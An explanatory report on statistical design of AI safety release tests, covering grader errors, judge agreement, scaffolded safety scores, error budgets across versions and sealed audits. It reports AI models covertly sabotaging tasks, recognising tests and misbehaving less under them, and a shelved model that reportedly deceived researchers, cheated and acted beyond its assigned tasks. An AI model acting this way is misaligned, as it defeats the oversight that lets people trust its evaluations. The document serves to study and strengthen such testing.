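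Here that gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 1%, which is right. But if the company thinks its grader wrongly flags 2.5% of good conversations when the real figure is 2%, the formula gives 0.43%, and a model at the limit appears to be well below it.

A more reliable method is to have people read every flagged conversation and count only the confirmed ones. This removes the false flags but not the misses. Because the grader misses 10% of bad conversations, a behaviour with a 1% rate will appear to have a 0.9% rate, so the company needs 332 clean trials instead of 299. If the grader caught only half of the bad conversations, the company would need 598. The company therefore has to measure what share the grader catches by having people label some conversations that the grader passed.

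That share can vary widely between behaviours. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges assess the same responses in several scenarios. The judges' average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.89 out of 1 for requests that mixed languages but 0.44 for sycophancy. For sycophancy, two general-purpose models agreed with each other at 0.80, but a specialised safety judge agreed with them at only 0.24 and 0.28. A company using only one of the three judges could not have detected this disagreement.

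Even full agreement among judges may not be conclusive. In one scenario, all three judges agreed perfectly, but Li and colleagues don't count that as independent confirmation.

### A preregistered study of safety scores

Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, software that breaks a task into steps, gives the model tools or has it check its own work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether a model's safety scores still hold when it runs inside a scaffold. The February 2026 versions of six models answered questions about social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy and when to refuse a request, both directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers.

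Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance, along with an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points, the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. To show that a scaffold makes no practical difference, Gringras started from the null hypothesis that it changes the share of safe answers by 2 points or more, and rejected this only if a 90% confidence interval for the change lay entirely within the margin. This is the "unsafe" null again, and it distinguishes evidence of no harm from a lack of evidence.

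A scaffold that lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.2. The drop was statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent. A scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer gave a similar result. But a map-reduce scaffold, which splits each question into parts and combines the answers, lowered the share by 7.3 points.

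A fixed margin suits some scores better than others, because a 2-point fall from 98% doubles the number of unsafe answers, while the same fall from 70% increases it by only about 7%. Gringras therefore also checked each benchmark separately, and could show equivalence in only 4 of 12 comparisons.

In the registered plan, the questions meant to measure sycophancy mistakenly tested factual knowledge about AI, such as whether the model uses a particular mechanism. Gringras registered an addendum with a real sycophancy benchmark and kept the original questions as a control. The paper also lists nine points where the work departed from the plan, four of which Gringras later corrected. A reader can then judge whether the changes favoured a particular result.

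The map-reduce result suggested a new hypothesis that the scaffold might have changed the format of the test and not the model's safety, because splitting a multiple-choice question usually strips out the answer options. Gringras tested the effect of format with 4,400 more answers from five models. Gringras designed this experiment before collecting its data, but still labels it exploratory because the earlier results had prompted it.

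On the same sycophancy questions, models gave independent answers 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.2 first in one format and Claude Opus 4.6 first in the other. On the bias questions, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. A fixed key scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the others, so some of the difference may come from the scoring. The scores still differed between formats by much more than the 2 points that Gringras thought could affect a release.

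The scoring method could reverse a finding. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by searching for keywords, although the plan called for an AI judge. When Gringras compared the two methods on five exploratory findings, keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For DeepSeek, an apparent fall of 14.2 points under keyword scoring became a rise of 3.6 under the AI judge. In a separate test of commercial agent software, a bug counted the word "I" as an answer letter and created a false gap of 48 points between two products. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw answers, and the gap shrank to 15 points after correction.

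Gringras advises against using a single safety score for release decisions. With map-reduce, Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 became 18.8 points better, but the average over five models changed by only 0.4 points. Gringras also estimated how reliably an overall score distinguishes models when the benchmarks and scaffolds change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the score's reliability could be anywhere from none to high.

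That interval is wide partly because the calculation used only five models, and it doesn't rule out a better composite. But a company shouldn't base a release on a score of unknown reliability when it could test each behaviour against its own limit, in the scaffold its customers will use. Separate limits also keep a good result on bias from making up for a bad one on sabotage.

### Testing one version after another

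If a model fails, the company changes it and tests again. Each attempt gives a dangerous version another chance to pass by luck. In October 2026, deVadoss simulated a system going through 24 certifications, each with 400 new cases and a failure limit of 5%. About 70% of the versions were good, with a failure rate of 2%. The others had a failure rate of exactly 5%, which just breaks the limit.

The simulation compared three ways of spending an error budget of 0.05. Halving is a form of alpha-spending that starts at 0.025 and uses half as much each time. Resetting uses 0.05 every time, which deVadoss considers the usual practice. Alpha-investing regains some of the budget with each version it certifies.

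| Budget | Chance of certifying at least one bad version | Good versions certified |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1% | 21% |
| Resetting | 23% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 92% |

Halving the error limit with each attempt rejects nearly all bad versions, but it soon almost never certifies good ones. By the 24th attempt, a version has to pass all 400 cases, which a good version does about 0.03% of the time.

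Alpha-investing did slightly worse than resetting on both measures. It limits something close to the FDR instead, and here about 3% of the certificates were false. That limit would still hold if most versions were bad, whereas resetting might then produce mostly false certificates. But alpha-investing suits a regulator with many minor products better than a company for which one bad release could be a disaster.

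The 23% and 34% are also close to a worst case. When deVadoss gave the bad versions a failure rate of 8%, all three budgets certified a bad version in fewer than 0.1% of the simulated histories. So resetting does little damage if bad versions are clearly bad, but it is riskier if a company keeps adjusting a model until it just gets past the limit. The original plan used the 8% rate. deVadoss added the versions at exactly 5% after the first run, and recorded the change, because the original plan couldn't show how the budgets differ.

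As with updates to an AI analyst, more test cases can make up for the shrinking alpha. With about 2,000 cases instead of 400, a good version would pass even the 24th certification about nine times in ten. The company also has to count every version of the model against one budget. Otherwise, as deVadoss notes, it could split one product into several and start a new budget for each.

### When the model recognises the test

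All these calculations assume that the model will behave in use as it does in the test. But models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did in the sabotage scenario. One objection is that if this suspicion changes what a model does, the confidence level of a release test means very little.

The objection is serious, and more trials don't answer it. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a system fails in 6% of real cases, above the limit of 5%, but fails 60% less often when it recognises a test. An audit of 400 cases wrongly certifies the system 0.2% of the time if the system never recognises the test, 9% if it recognises half of the cases as tests and 74% if it recognises all of them. In the last case, a larger audit would give a more precise estimate of the system's 2.4% failure rate under test, not of its 6% failure rate in real cases.

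If the company can estimate how much a model reduces its sabotage when it recognizes a test, it can tighten the limit to compensate. Suppose recognition cuts sabotage by at most 60%. To show that the real rate is below 1%, the company must show that the test rate is below 0.4%, which takes 748 trials without sabotage. But no number of such trials is enough for a model that never misbehaves when it suspects a test.

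deVadoss's own answer is a sealed audit. Before the system handles any real cases, an auditor picks at random which ones to check and publishes an encrypted record of the choice, so that nobody can change it later. The system can't tell which cases the auditor will check because they are all real. In the simulation, this kept wrongful certification at 0.2%, however good the system was at recognising tests.

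A sealed audit works only once people are using the model. A company could run one while only its own staff have access, although staff may use the model differently from the public. Someone independent also has to be able to tell afterwards whether the model sabotaged a task, and by then any sabotage has already happened. deVadoss tested the idea only on simulated numbers, without a language model.

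If a model may recognise a release test, a good result supports only the claim that the behaviour is rare in tests of this kind. The company can rely more on a bad result, because there is little reason to expect better in real use from a model that sabotages tasks even when it might suspect a test.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. The model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

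This is a clear case of an evaluation that bore on a release. It also fits the null hypothesis that a model is unsafe, under which a company can hold back a model because there is too little evidence to clear it, without proving that it is dangerous. If the tests raised a false alarm, OpenAI lost some time and revenue, whereas a danger the tests missed would have reached its users.

The reports don't explain what standard OpenAI applied, so the public can't tell whether it had set a maximum rate of deception or made a judgement after reading the transcripts. OpenAI's published rule for dangerous capabilities has no number either. The *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, rules out deploying a model with "High" capabilities until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group advises on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice. This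 rule leaves room for judgement about dangers that nobody foresaw, but it also lets the people who want to release a model decide afterwards what counts as sufficient.

On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing and close monitoring under internal deployment, so the first decision that depends on an alignment test may come well before public release.

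### A filled-in specification

A company can write its limits in a form an outsider could check. The specification below is for the hypothetical coding agent, and the company would set it before testing the first version.

| Stage | Error named | Unit counted | Limit | Confidence | Data | Grader | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Reporting a behaviour that the agent doesn't have | One reported behaviour | At most 30% of the list false | An average over many lists, with no guarantee for any one list | New queries, written after the searching AI has stated the behaviour | An AI judge, with a person reading some transcripts for each behaviour | Engineers investigate. Nobody retrains or clears the agent because of this list alone. |
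| Release | Clearing an agent that covertly sabotages 1% or more of its tasks | One task, each from a different software project | At most three confirmed sabotages in 1,113 tasks | 99% for each version, and so at least 95% over five versions | New tasks for each version, in the scaffold that customers will use | An AI judge known to catch at least 90% of sabotage, with two people checking every flag | If the agent passes this and every other release test, the company may release it. If not, the company changes it and uses up one of the five attempts. |

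The figure of 1,113 tasks combines several of the earlier adjustments. A grader that catches 90% of sabotage makes a 1% rate look like 0.9%. At that rate, 1,113 tasks produce three or fewer confirmed sabotages just under 1% of the time. Testing five versions, each with a 1% chance of error, uses up the whole error budget of 5%. An agent that sabotages one task in 1,000 passes about 98% of the time. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of good transcripts, people would have to read only about 22 false flags for each version.

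The company replaces tasks that crash before the agent has a chance to sabotage anything, and doesn't count them towards the 1,113. If the search finds another serious behaviour, the company adds a release test for it and keeps the limits on the existing tests. The company should also investigate each of the three permitted sabotages, because an agent that passes the test may still have done something so bad that nobody would want to release it.

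The specification doesn't solve test recognition. The company could first release the agent to a small group of customers and have an outsider run a sealed audit of their tasks. The audit needs its own error limit, written down beforehand, and the company has to be able to withdraw the agent if it fails the audit.
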